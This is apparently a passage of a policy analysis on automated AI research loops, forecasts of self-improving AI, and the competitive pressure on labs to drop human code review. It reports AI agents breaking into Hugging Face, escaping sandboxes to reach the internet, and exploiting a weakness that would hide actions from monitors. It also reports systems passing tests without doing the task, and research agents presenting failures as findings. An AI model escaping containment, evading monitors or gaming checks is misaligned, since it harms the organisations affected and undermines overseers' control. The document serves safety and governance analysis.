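The computing time each test takes limits how many ideas the loop can try. AlphaEvolve typically needs thousands of proposals, and testing each one can take around 100 hours of computing. At that rate, testing 1,000 versions would take 100,000 hours. To reduce this, the system can run easier tests first. If a one-hour test eliminates nine versions out of ten, the total falls to 11,000 hours. A team that reviews 10 changes a day would need 100 days to read all 1,000 versions, but if the tests pick the winner, a person can review just that one.

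### What AlphaEvolve improved at Google

According to Google DeepMind's 2025 announcement, AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide up a large matrix multiplication used in training Gemini, Google's language model. That operation became 23% faster, but Gemini's training time fell by only 1%. By Amdahl's law, the operation must have taken about 5% of the training time, so even an instant version would have saved no more than that.

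AlphaEvolve also found a scheduling rule that recovers 0.7% of Google's computing capacity worldwide, and it sped up FlashAttention, a routine that many language models use, by up to 32.5%. Optimising an operation like the one in Gemini used to take experts weeks and now takes days of automated experiments.

Gemini models write AlphaEvolve's proposals, so faster Gemini training completes a feedback loop, but the loop was weak. In the growth model's original calibration, algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a gain of 1% about every three days. People also still chose what to improve and wrote the scoring functions, and the language models did not change during a search.

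A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a core part of the company's infrastructure and a regular tool for designing its AI chips. In two days, the system found better rules for deciding which data to keep in fast memory, a job that had taken people months. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. Klarna's code may have had more room for improvement than Gemini's. Google DeepMind selected these successes and does not report how many attempts failed.

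The design does not depend on Google's own software. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmark problems.

### An agent that edits its own code

A coding agent is a language model plus a program that gives it tools and instructions. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that rewrites that program. The name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical AI that changes its own code only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each change instead.

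In each of 80 rounds, the system picks an agent from its archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. That agent studies records of its own benchmark attempts, chooses a feature to add and edits its code to create a new agent. If the new agent can still edit code, it joins the archive and attempts more benchmark tasks. One useful change let agents edit part of a file instead of replacing all of it. Another had them attempt a task several times and choose the best solution.

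| Test | Original agent | Best agent found |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot, the 50 tasks used in the search | 14.0% | 38.0% |
| Polyglot, full benchmark | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, with a newer model in both agents | 19.0% | 59.5% |

About a third of the apparent gain on Polyglot, a test of programming in several languages, disappeared on the full benchmark. Some loss is likely whenever a loop keeps the best of many noisy scores, because the best score is partly luck. But the improvements also helped a model that the search had never used (last row), which suggests that they were real.

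Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the original agent made all the changes. Its gains soon tapered off, which is evidence that better agents were also better at improving agents. But the underlying language model, the benchmarks and the rule for choosing which agent to develop all stayed fixed. Zhang and colleagues left retraining the model for future work because it needs so much computing. Even without retraining, a single run on SWE-bench took about two weeks.

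### Successors in 2026

Some later systems change parts that the Darwin Gödel Machine left fixed. Two ancestors of its best SWE-bench agent had scored lower than their parents, so an agent's score can be a poor guide to how well its descendants will do. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes, therefore guides its search with a measure that covers an agent's whole lineage. Another successor, Hyperagents, can also edit the procedure it uses to modify itself, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026).

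Other loops work on the training of AI models. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, list several from 2026:

- Autoresearch, by Andrej Karpathy, repeatedly edits the training code of a small language model and scores the result on a fixed measure.
- The company Prime Intellect had agents search for faster ways to train NanoGPT, another small model, and reports that they beat its human baseline.
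- AIDE2, from the company Weco, improves the tools and instructions of another automated experiment loop. It tests the changes on separate benchmarks, which should help to weed out lucky winners.

Small models make each trial cheap. The drawback is that an improvement in a small model may not work in a large one.

### Anthropic's training-code test

Anthropic gives each model it releases some code that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

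Anthropic cautions that the 52-fold figure is not a real-world training speed-up, because it depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is. If the original code takes 52 minutes and Claude's version takes one, the speed-up is 52-fold. If an engineer had already cut the time to two minutes, Claude's version would be only twice as fast. Companies have presumably already tuned the code for their largest models carefully, since a 1% saving on Gemini was worth announcing.

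The rise from 3 to 52 is more informative, because every model starts from the same code. It shows that Claude became much better at this kind of optimisation within a year. The comparison with people is looser, because someone who worked on the code for a week might get well beyond 4, and Anthropic does not say how long Claude took.

### Why the gains shrink

The benefit of optimising one part of training shrinks, as in the earlier example of a training process with two steps. If A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two steps, Cunningham and colleagues calculate overall efficiency A from:

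1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

A 1% improvement in one training step raises overall efficiency by 1% times that step's share of training time, and this share shrinks as the step gets faster. A step that takes 5% of training time takes 2.6% once it runs twice as fast, and 0.5% once it runs ten times as fast. At that point, another 1% improvement raises overall efficiency by only 0.005%.

A company can then apply the loop to another operation. If ten operations together took half the training time and each became 23% faster, training time would fall by about 9%. To sustain that rate, the company would have to keep finding inefficient operations that take up much of the training time, so automated optimisation may speed up progress only temporarily.

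Cunningham and colleagues reason from first principles that AI will help most where results are easy to check, and they ask for data on which kinds of algorithm have gained the most. Sunehag describes an S-shaped pattern in which a new method brings rapid progress, then smaller gains as its opportunities run out, until another new method restarts the process. Whether automated loops can sustain an acceleration therefore depends partly on whether AI can find new methods as well as refine old ones.

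### An open question with a score

Anthropic has tried giving agents the unsolved problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. This matters for safety because people may have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

The project still had a numerical score, the share of the gap between a floor and a ceiling that a method recovered. The floor was the weak supervisor's own performance, and the ceiling was the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. If the floor were 60% and the ceiling 80%, a method that brought the strong model to 70% would recover half the gap.

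Two researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents recovered 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing. In the example, these results correspond to 64.6% and 79.4%. If the researchers worked 40 hours each, the agents' combined time was ten times theirs, but the agents designed every experiment. People only chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules.

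The result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models, which are the ones that most need supervision. Anthropic does not say how much of the gain disappeared. A loop that selects methods by their score on one set of models may favour methods that suit only those models. Computing the score also requires correct answers, which people may not have when they cannot check a model's work.

Kirgis and colleagues classify what is evidently the same project as a verifiable task rather than open-ended research, because a program scores the outcome. Both descriptions are fair, since the agents could choose their methods but not what counted as success.

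### Research without a score

Kirgis and colleagues wanted to know how agents would do without such a score. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One concerned the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data that differs from what it was built to handle.

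For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model use and a separate budget for chips. An author of the original paper then graded the agent's paper as a conference reviewer would.

The agents reviewed the literature, repaired failing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People had to fix one fault in OpenClaw, the software that ran the agents, but they did none of the research engineering. In a survey beforehand, nine of 11 collaborators expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

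Even so, the authors gave the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had begun with sensible hypotheses, similar to the authors' own first ideas, but gave them up after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. They then presented the failures as findings. Viet Nguyen, who graded one paper, called it "a huge leap" to conclude from a few failed signals that no useful signal existed. The other agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent.

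Each agent could send drafts to an AI reviewer throughout. The reviewer never recommended acceptance, and its reviews raised many of the objections that the authors later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but they needed to start again with a different approach. A low score in AlphaEvolve rules out one proposal among thousands, but an agent that abandons a research direction may lose days of work. It has to judge whether the idea is wrong or the experiment was too small, and it can't tell which from a rejection alone.

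Two papers are a small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and the graders may have preferred their own approaches. These biases probably don't explain the rejections, because the AI reviewers found many of the same faults. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's own agent software, failed in much the same ways. The results may not apply to easier, more incremental questions. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models.

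### Can a test replace a reviewer?

A test can replace a reviewer's check for correctness when its score measures the whole goal. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969 needs. The goal was to use as few multiplications as possible, and a computer can confirm that the method is exact. A reviewer could add little to that check, although a mathematician might still want to understand why the method works.

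Most software has goals that are harder to score. The Darwin Gödel Machine selected agents on SWE-bench Verified, but METR's maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed that benchmark's tests. An agent can therefore raise its score without learning to write code that a project would accept. Sunehag makes a similar point about stories, which can fail to be compelling even if every passage is well written. A codebase can go wrong in the same way if every change passes its tests but nobody considers how the changes fit together. Systems also sometimes pass a test without doing the task its designers intended.

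Better tests would help, but they take human work. Google DeepMind says it set up most of its mathematical experiments with AlphaEvolve within hours. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts who used AlphaEvolve for mathematical discovery, reports that the experts spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and scores that led to valid solutions. Finding the right score may take much longer than setting up a first run.

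A language model could judge some qualities that a formula misses. AlphaEvolve can already use one to grade the simplicity of a program. Kirgis and colleagues think that a reliable AI judge of research could bring rapid progress, because developers could train agents on its verdicts. But both papers in their study deserved rejection, so a judge that rejected everything would have looked as good as a reliable one. Researchers would have to test AI reviewers on both strong and weak papers to see whether they can tell the difference.

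People may still want to check the winning candidate when a mistake would be expensive. AlphaEvolve proposed removing unnecessary bits from a circuit in one of Google's AI chips, and VentureBeat's *Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code* reports that the chip's designers checked the change for correctness. A fault in a manufactured chip is much harder to repair than one in software, and the designers had only one proposal to check.

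Code review also keeps people familiar with the code, which automated scoring does not. AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule is short enough for Google's engineers to read and debug, but Zhang and colleagues warn that repeated self-modification could produce code too complicated for people to understand. They also warn that if the benchmark does not measure safety, a loop could amplify unsafe behaviour over successive generations. They kept a record of every change, which lets people trace a problem afterwards but doesn't ensure that anyone will notice the problem.

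Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much AI research at the leading companies is open-ended and how much consists of improving a fixed measure. If four fifths of the work could run in scored loops without people and the rest stayed at human speed, Amdahl's law would limit the overall speed-up to fivefold. The limit would rise if AI learned to judge open-ended work, or if companies found ways to score more of it.

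Where a loop works, a company can have people review the test and the winning versions instead of every proposal. This takes far less time, but it makes reviewing the test more important. A faulty test can skew the choice of every later version, so its effects can spread further than those of a single faulty change that slips through review.

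## How review could affect timing and competition between AI developers

A company whose staff read only the tests and the winning versions gets through far more work, and its rivals may feel they have to do the same. How strong that pressure is depends on how soon AI research could run without people and whether a company that pulls ahead can keep its lead.

### Forecasts of automated AI research

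Clark (2026) estimates in *Automating AI Research* a more than 60% chance that, by the end of 2028, an AI system could plausibly build its own successor without human involvement. His estimate for 2027 is 30%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*. Clark argues mainly from benchmarks. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of published papers, the best score on the hardest tasks rose from about 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025. On a harder test, in which agents fine-tune small language models, the best agents scored 25% to 28%, compared with 51% for versions made by human researchers. He concludes that AI can already do much of AI engineering, and perhaps all of it, but that it is still unclear how much of AI research it can do.

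Clark discusses supervision as a safety problem and does not estimate how much time it takes. He calculates that if a method of aligning AI systems works 99.9% of the time and its errors accumulate, it is about 95% reliable after 50 generations of models and about 61% after 500. People could slow that decline by finding and repairing errors between generations, but each generation would then take longer.

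OpenAI aims to build an "automated AI researcher" by March 2028 and says it would work under human supervision. A company's target is weaker evidence of timing than a forecast, because companies may set ambitious targets to motivate staff or impress investors.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicts when a company will have an "Automated Coder", meaning that it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median date was mid-2028 and Eli Lifland's was mid-2030. In August, the group reported slightly earlier dates and a new method based on uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up engineers. Kokotajlo assumes that uplift is currently 2, that uplift minus 1 doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 then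 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of spring 2028.

The date of the milestone depends much more on how quickly the gain from AI doubles than on how large the gain is today. If AI now makes engineers only 1.5 times as fast, the milestone comes one doubling, or five months, later. If the gain doubles every ten months instead of every five, the milestone moves to early 2030.

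In a pilot survey, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely AI progress was to accelerate threefold before 2029. Eight AI forecasting experts gave a median probability of 20%, and ten "superforecasters", people with excellent records on other questions, gave 8%. Progress here meant growth in effective compute, which combines larger training runs with better algorithms. A threefold acceleration meant that two years would bring as much growth as the six years from 2018 to 2024.

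When the forecasters assumed that AI could outdo human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the medians moved to 20.5% and 18%. METR later found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, which suggests that these probabilities may be too low. But that finding covers only one company and uses a different measure of progress.

A larger panel expects much slower change. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. If that happens, the median forecast for the date is 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. To meet the definition, one AI system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at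 least 90% of the tasks, for at most five times the cost of human labour. AI could automate AI research long before it met that standard in law, accounting and sales.

The panel has also underestimated progress in programming. In late 2025, its median expert predicted that the best score on a set of hard programming problems would reach 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that an OpenAI model reached 33% soon after the survey closed. This is a reason to expect earlier dates than the panel's, at least for programming.

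| Source | Event | Date or probability | Could it happen with full human code review? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark | AI could build its successor alone | Over 60% by end of 2028 | Yes, a company need not use the ability |
| OpenAI | Automated AI researcher, supervised by people | Target of March 2028 | Yes |
| AI Futures Project | A company would sooner lose its engineers than its AI | Medians of mid-2028 and mid-2030 | Possibly, but review would limit uplift |
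| METR | Effective compute grows three times as fast | 20% and 8% before 2029 | Less likely if review slows research |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI outperforms professionals in non-physical work | Medians of 2050 and 2047 | Yes |

### How far review could move the dates

None of these forecasts treats human code review as a separate step. Most predict AI's capabilities, but review affects how much a company lets AI do. Cunningham and colleagues similarly distinguish research that AI *could* automate from research that it *has* automated, and note that regulation or slow adoption could keep people involved. In an interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, Clark described a system that would make a better version of itself "completely autonomously" when somebody asked. A company with such a system could still insist on reading the code first.

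The AI Futures Project's August forecasts assume that development goes as fast as is technically possible, so they exclude delays chosen by a company or government. Its uplift method also assumes that human work almost disappears. If a company's engineers still spent 5% of the original hours reading code, then by Amdahl's law the company could never pass Kokotajlo's 20-fold threshold, however capable its agents became.

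If a company that keeps full review is two years from a milestone, and review takes up 5% of the time its research takes, dropping review would bring the milestone forward by about five weeks. If review takes up 25%, the gain would be six months. These rough estimates assume that the share stays constant and that the time saved goes into research. The share could grow as agents speed up the rest of the work, which would increase the gain from dropping review.

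Five weeks is very short compared with the two years between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians, so at 5% the review rule hardly affects anyone's forecast. It may still matter to two companies that are only a few months apart.

### Whether gains from coding tools spread

In a 2008 debate, Yudkowsky argued that a single project with self-improving AI could advance so quickly that it left the rest of the world behind. The economist Robin Hanson replied that progress comes from many small innovations, which firms sell to and copy from one another, so no project is likely to get far ahead alone. The AI researcher Paul Christiano came to a similar view in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*. He expected AI that is moderately good at improving AI to arrive before AI that is extremely good at it, so progress would accelerate gradually and competitors would have weaker versions of the same tools along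 the way.

So far, events look more like Hanson's and Christiano's picture. Coding agents are ordinary products, and Claude Code was earning more than $2.5 billion a year by early February 2026, nine months after its release. The lead on benchmarks has moved between companies. In the results Clark collects, an OpenAI model led on CORE-Bench in 2024 and an Anthropic model in 2025. On a benchmark of machine learning competitions, the lead passed from OpenAI to Google. The AI Futures Project puts the best Chinese models, many of which anyone can download, about four months behind the leading American ones on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its forecasters think the real gap may be larger, because they doubt China has a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview.

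But a developer can use its best model internally before anyone else can buy it. The frontier has been rising by about 15 points a year on the index, so a four-month lead amounts to 5 points. At the 9% per point that engineers' reports imply, those 5 points give the leader 54% more research effort, or 16% more if labour is only a third of research inputs. If rivals can buy the leader's model after two months, these advantages fall to 24% and 8%.

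Developers may also prevent rivals from using their models for such work. Willison quotes the AI researcher Jeremy Howard, who complained in June that Anthropic used its top model for frontier research while saying it would sabotage others who tried to do the same. Howard suggested that the company with the best model should not use it for frontier research, while everyone else should have access to it. He claimed that the frontier would then stop advancing, but a rival could still use the model to build a better one. The rule would, however, make it harder for any company to stay ahead.

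Compute favours concentration more clearly. If two companies have equally good models, the one with more chips can run more copies and more experiments. The AI Futures Project estimates that China has about 12% of the world's AI compute, though its forecasters are unsure of this figure. If AI eventually does all the research, Anthropic expects the pace to depend entirely on compute and on how efficiently AI systems use it.

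### Whether a lead lasts

The growth model of the feedback loop can help compare the two pictures. If two companies have the same fixed staff and chips, learn nothing from each other, and are four months apart, the follower goes through the same stages as the leader, always four months later. If the product in the model is below one, growth slows over time and the capability gap between the companies shrinks. If the product is above one, growth speeds up and the gap widens, even though the follower is still four months behind.

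A lead therefore starts to widen by itself at the same threshold where acceleration becomes self-sustaining. At the estimated 0.56, a lead would shrink in value even if companies didn't copy each other, and copying would shrink it further. This comparison assumes that companies have equal money and chips, so the leader could still stay far ahead by attracting more money and buying more chips.

Dropping review is one way for the follower to catch up. If review takes up 5% of research time, dropping it saves about 18 days a year, and the follower needs nearly seven years to close a four-month gap. If review takes up 25%, dropping it saves three months a year and closes the gap in 16 months. These estimates leave out the time the follower would lose to faults that reviewers would have caught.

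### A game between two companies

We can model the pressure to drop review as a game. Two companies, A and B, each decide whether to keep or drop human review without knowing the other's choice. If only one drops review, it moves faster and takes the lead. The lead is worth 10, a tie is worth 5 to each, and trailing is worth nothing. A company that drops review also loses d, the average harm it suffers from the extra failures.

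| | B keeps review | B drops review |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps review | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets 0, B gets 10 − d |
| A drops review | A gets 10 − d, B gets 0 | A gets 5 − d, B gets 5 − d |

Dropping review moves A from a tie to the lead if B keeps review, and from last place to a tie if B drops it. In both cases A gains 5 and loses d, so A should drop review whenever d is below 5, and B faces the same choice.

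At d = 2, both companies drop review and get 3 each, although each would have got 5 if both had kept it. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to keep review does not solve it, because each company does better by breaking the promise. At d = 7, both keep review without any agreement, because a company that dropped it to gain a lead worth 10 would have only 3 left after subtracting d.

The game exaggerates the temptation to drop review by assuming that doing so is certain to change the order. If it changes the order only with probability q, and the companies otherwise tie, the expected gain falls from 5 to 5q. If q is one in five, the expected gain is 1, so any d above 1 is enough to preserve review. A company has little to gain by dropping the review that remains if it already reviews only a small part of its research code, or if its experiments are held up by a shortage of chips. Evidence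 on how much review slows research therefore also helps show how strongly competition threatens review.

The companies may also lose different amounts by dropping review. If this loss, d, is 7 for A and 3 for B, B drops review and takes the lead, while A keeps review and trails. Anthropic had much the same worry, writing that a slowdown could let the least cautious developers catch up. In this example, a rule that raised B's loss above 5 would preserve review at both companies, and A would get 5 instead of nothing.

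Companies also compete more than once. Suppose each keeps review until it discovers that the other has dropped it, and then drops review for good. If a company values each round at a fraction δ of the round before, and a breach takes n rounds to discover, keeping review pays when:

δⁿ ≥ 1 − d/5

At d = 2, if dropping review would be discovered after one round, a company keeps reviewing code as long as it values the next round at least 60% as much as the current one. If discovery would take four rounds, the threshold rises to 88%. Discovery might take a long time, because outsiders cannot easily see how carefully a company reads its code. The threat of later retaliation also works only if later rounds matter, so it would fail if one company's lead could become permanent, as Yudkowsky feared.

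### What moves the cost of dropping review

The cost d includes only the harm from failures that the company itself pays for. Suppose that dropping review causes average harm of 8, with 2 falling on the company and 6 on its customers or strangers. The company will drop review even though the total harm exceeds the gain from taking the lead. Liability raises d by making the company pay for more of the harm.

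Incidents can change a company's estimate of how much damage a failure would do. OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Each notice can reduce trust and take up staff time, and it gives managers a better idea of how much damage the next failure might do.

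Customers and investors could increase d, a company's expected loss from dropping review, by avoiding careless companies, but they may reward speed instead. Audits backed by a penalty can also increase it. If auditors discover half of the companies that drop a required review, and the penalty is 8, d would rise by 4, from 2 to 6, which would preserve review. Regular audits also help auditors discover violations sooner.

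Better automated checks lower d, because fewer faults get through when people stop reading. Competition would then lead companies to drop human review sooner, but this might do little harm if the checks are good enough. The danger is that a company overestimates them. Automated checking also uses compute. OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents, for example, adds about 20% to the inference compute that it covers, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). This overhead is not negligible, but it grows with the number of chips in use and does not depend on how fast people read.

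### A dropped pledge and a conditional offer

Anthropic's conduct in early 2026 fits the game well. The company had promised in its safety policy not to train a new system until it was certain that its safeguards were good enough. *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company dropped this commitment in February. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" to stop training alone while competitors pressed ahead. The new policy promised transparency and safety efforts to match those of rivals.

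In June Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier did the same and everyone could verify it. The offer was sensible for a company in a prisoner's dilemma, but it committed Anthropic to little because no system for verifying a pause existed. Anthropic pointed out that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and that whoever continued while others paused "could inherit the lead". A reputation for caution might also have been valuable to Anthropic with a share sale approaching.

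The commitment concerned safety measures for whole models, and Anthropic could have kept it while reviewing very little code. The February change therefore shows that competition can weaken a safety rule, but not that competition has weakened human code review. The clearest evidence that review is being reduced comes from a customer support firm with a target for its own output, and nothing suggests that a rival had dropped review first.

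### Pauses at OpenAI after incidents

The simple game doesn't account for a company slowing down alone because continuing has become too risky. OpenAI did this twice in 2026. After its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, it paused reinforcement learning (a stage of training in which models learn from the results of their actions) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. Help Net Security reports significant costs and delays to research.

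In September a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. Training resumed on 1 October after an 11-day pause, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape its research environments, and they found software flaws that let them reach the internet. OpenAI says it repaired the flaws. In an earlier review, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had found separate weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs, the Straits Times reports.

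These pauses are consistent with the game if the incidents raised OpenAI's estimate of d. They were also short, and restricting one model freed chips for others. In the week after OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model in August, compute for Astra-class reinforcement learning fell by a further 59.2%. Compute for reinforcement learning on other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the decline, so total reinforcement learning compute fell by only about 2%. OpenAI lost time on its most capable model, but much of its other research could continue, so the pause probably weakened its competitive position less than a full halt in research would have.

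All of this concerned containment, monitoring and the behaviour of models, and none of it required people to read more pull requests. OpenAI's new monitoring relies mainly on programs that inspect the models' activity and pass possible violations to automated investigators, which alert staff to the likely serious ones. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to stop the activity. People can therefore halt the work without approving every step. The system would probably catch an agent attacking a server more easily than a subtle mistake in the training code.

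### Anthropic's delay without an incident

In late November Anthropic announced that it would start pre-training its next top model in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks. The company wanted stronger safeguards in place first. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no safety incident had caused the delay, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety, security and monitoring, and was transferring more than 100 other employees. Smaller research projects continued, and Amodei expected them to make up for part of the delay.

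Anthropic's delay is harder to reconcile with the game than OpenAI's pauses. Anthropic had said in February that stopping alone would help nobody, yet it delayed its main training run without waiting for a rival to do the same. Its managers may have come to believe that d is much higher. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article, reports that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI believe their strongest internal models are no longer safe to release.

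The delay may also have done Anthropic little harm. The company had raised $81.3 billion by selling shares on 19 November, so it did not need a new model to attract money that month. Its share price rose by 16% on the day Amodei announced the delay, according to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, a fuller Chinese version of the article. A single day's price has many causes, but investors clearly did not punish the company. The six-week delay was also much shorter than the four-month lead that the leading models have over the best Chinese ones. A year's delay would be a harder test of whether Anthropic will accept losing its position.

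### Letters, pledges and audits

Many people inside the companies describe a situation much like the one in the game. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including Kaplan and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI research. Signing a statement takes little effort, so the signatures are weak evidence of what the signatories would give up, but better evidence that they think a company acting alone cannot solve the problem.

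Their employers soon said similar things in public. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that on 12 September the four biggest AI labs endorsed slower development within nine hours. By the end of the month, the labs had signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves. On 30 November, Amodei and the leaders of OpenAI called for further limits. But eleven weeks after the September pledges, there were no new laws and no real enforcement, according to Ya Libnan. In the game, pledges without enforcement do not change d.

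An agreement between AI companies to slow development might be illegal, because competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict output. UA.News reports that OpenAI asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be lawful. A law that imposed the same limits on every company would remove that problem and could also punish violations.

Amodei proposes such a law. It would require risk assessments, independent audits and outside evaluators with the same access as employees, and it would let regulators stop the release of a dangerous model. A developer could not use a much stronger new model to improve its successor for the first 60 to 90 days, with limited exceptions for safety work. If a generation of models takes six months to develop and the wait adds to that time, each generation would take eight or nine months. This would slow the feedback loop and give the leader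 less time to benefit from a model that nobody else could use. Companies could check the new model and its code during the wait, and rivals under the same law could not overtake them by skipping it.

OpenAI's leaders propose a ceiling on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. A company would have to prove its safeguards before moving to the next level, starting with people's ability to see and understand what a model is doing, which is close to one purpose of code review. OpenAI suggests comparing models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, but Pachocki admits that labs calculate it differently. Without a common measure, a company could claim to be below the ceiling while its rivals thought it was above it.

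David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's science and technology council, objects that rules like Amodei's would protect the largest developers. He says compliance brings fixed costs "that big labs can absorb" but makers of small custom models cannot. His objection holds if the rules apply to everyone, since a $5 million audit is trivial for a company with sales of $50 billion but ruinous for one with sales of $10 million. Amodei wants the rules to cover only developers at or near the frontier, but would let regulators decide where to set the threshold. Their choice will largely determine whether audits preserve careful checking among close rivals or just reduce the number of rivals.

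Neither proposal, as reported, requires a person to read the code that goes into a model. Auditors could check for this by randomly sampling merged changes and asking whether anyone at the company can explain them. Without such a check, a company could pass tests of its finished models, pause after serious incidents, and still let human code review decline.
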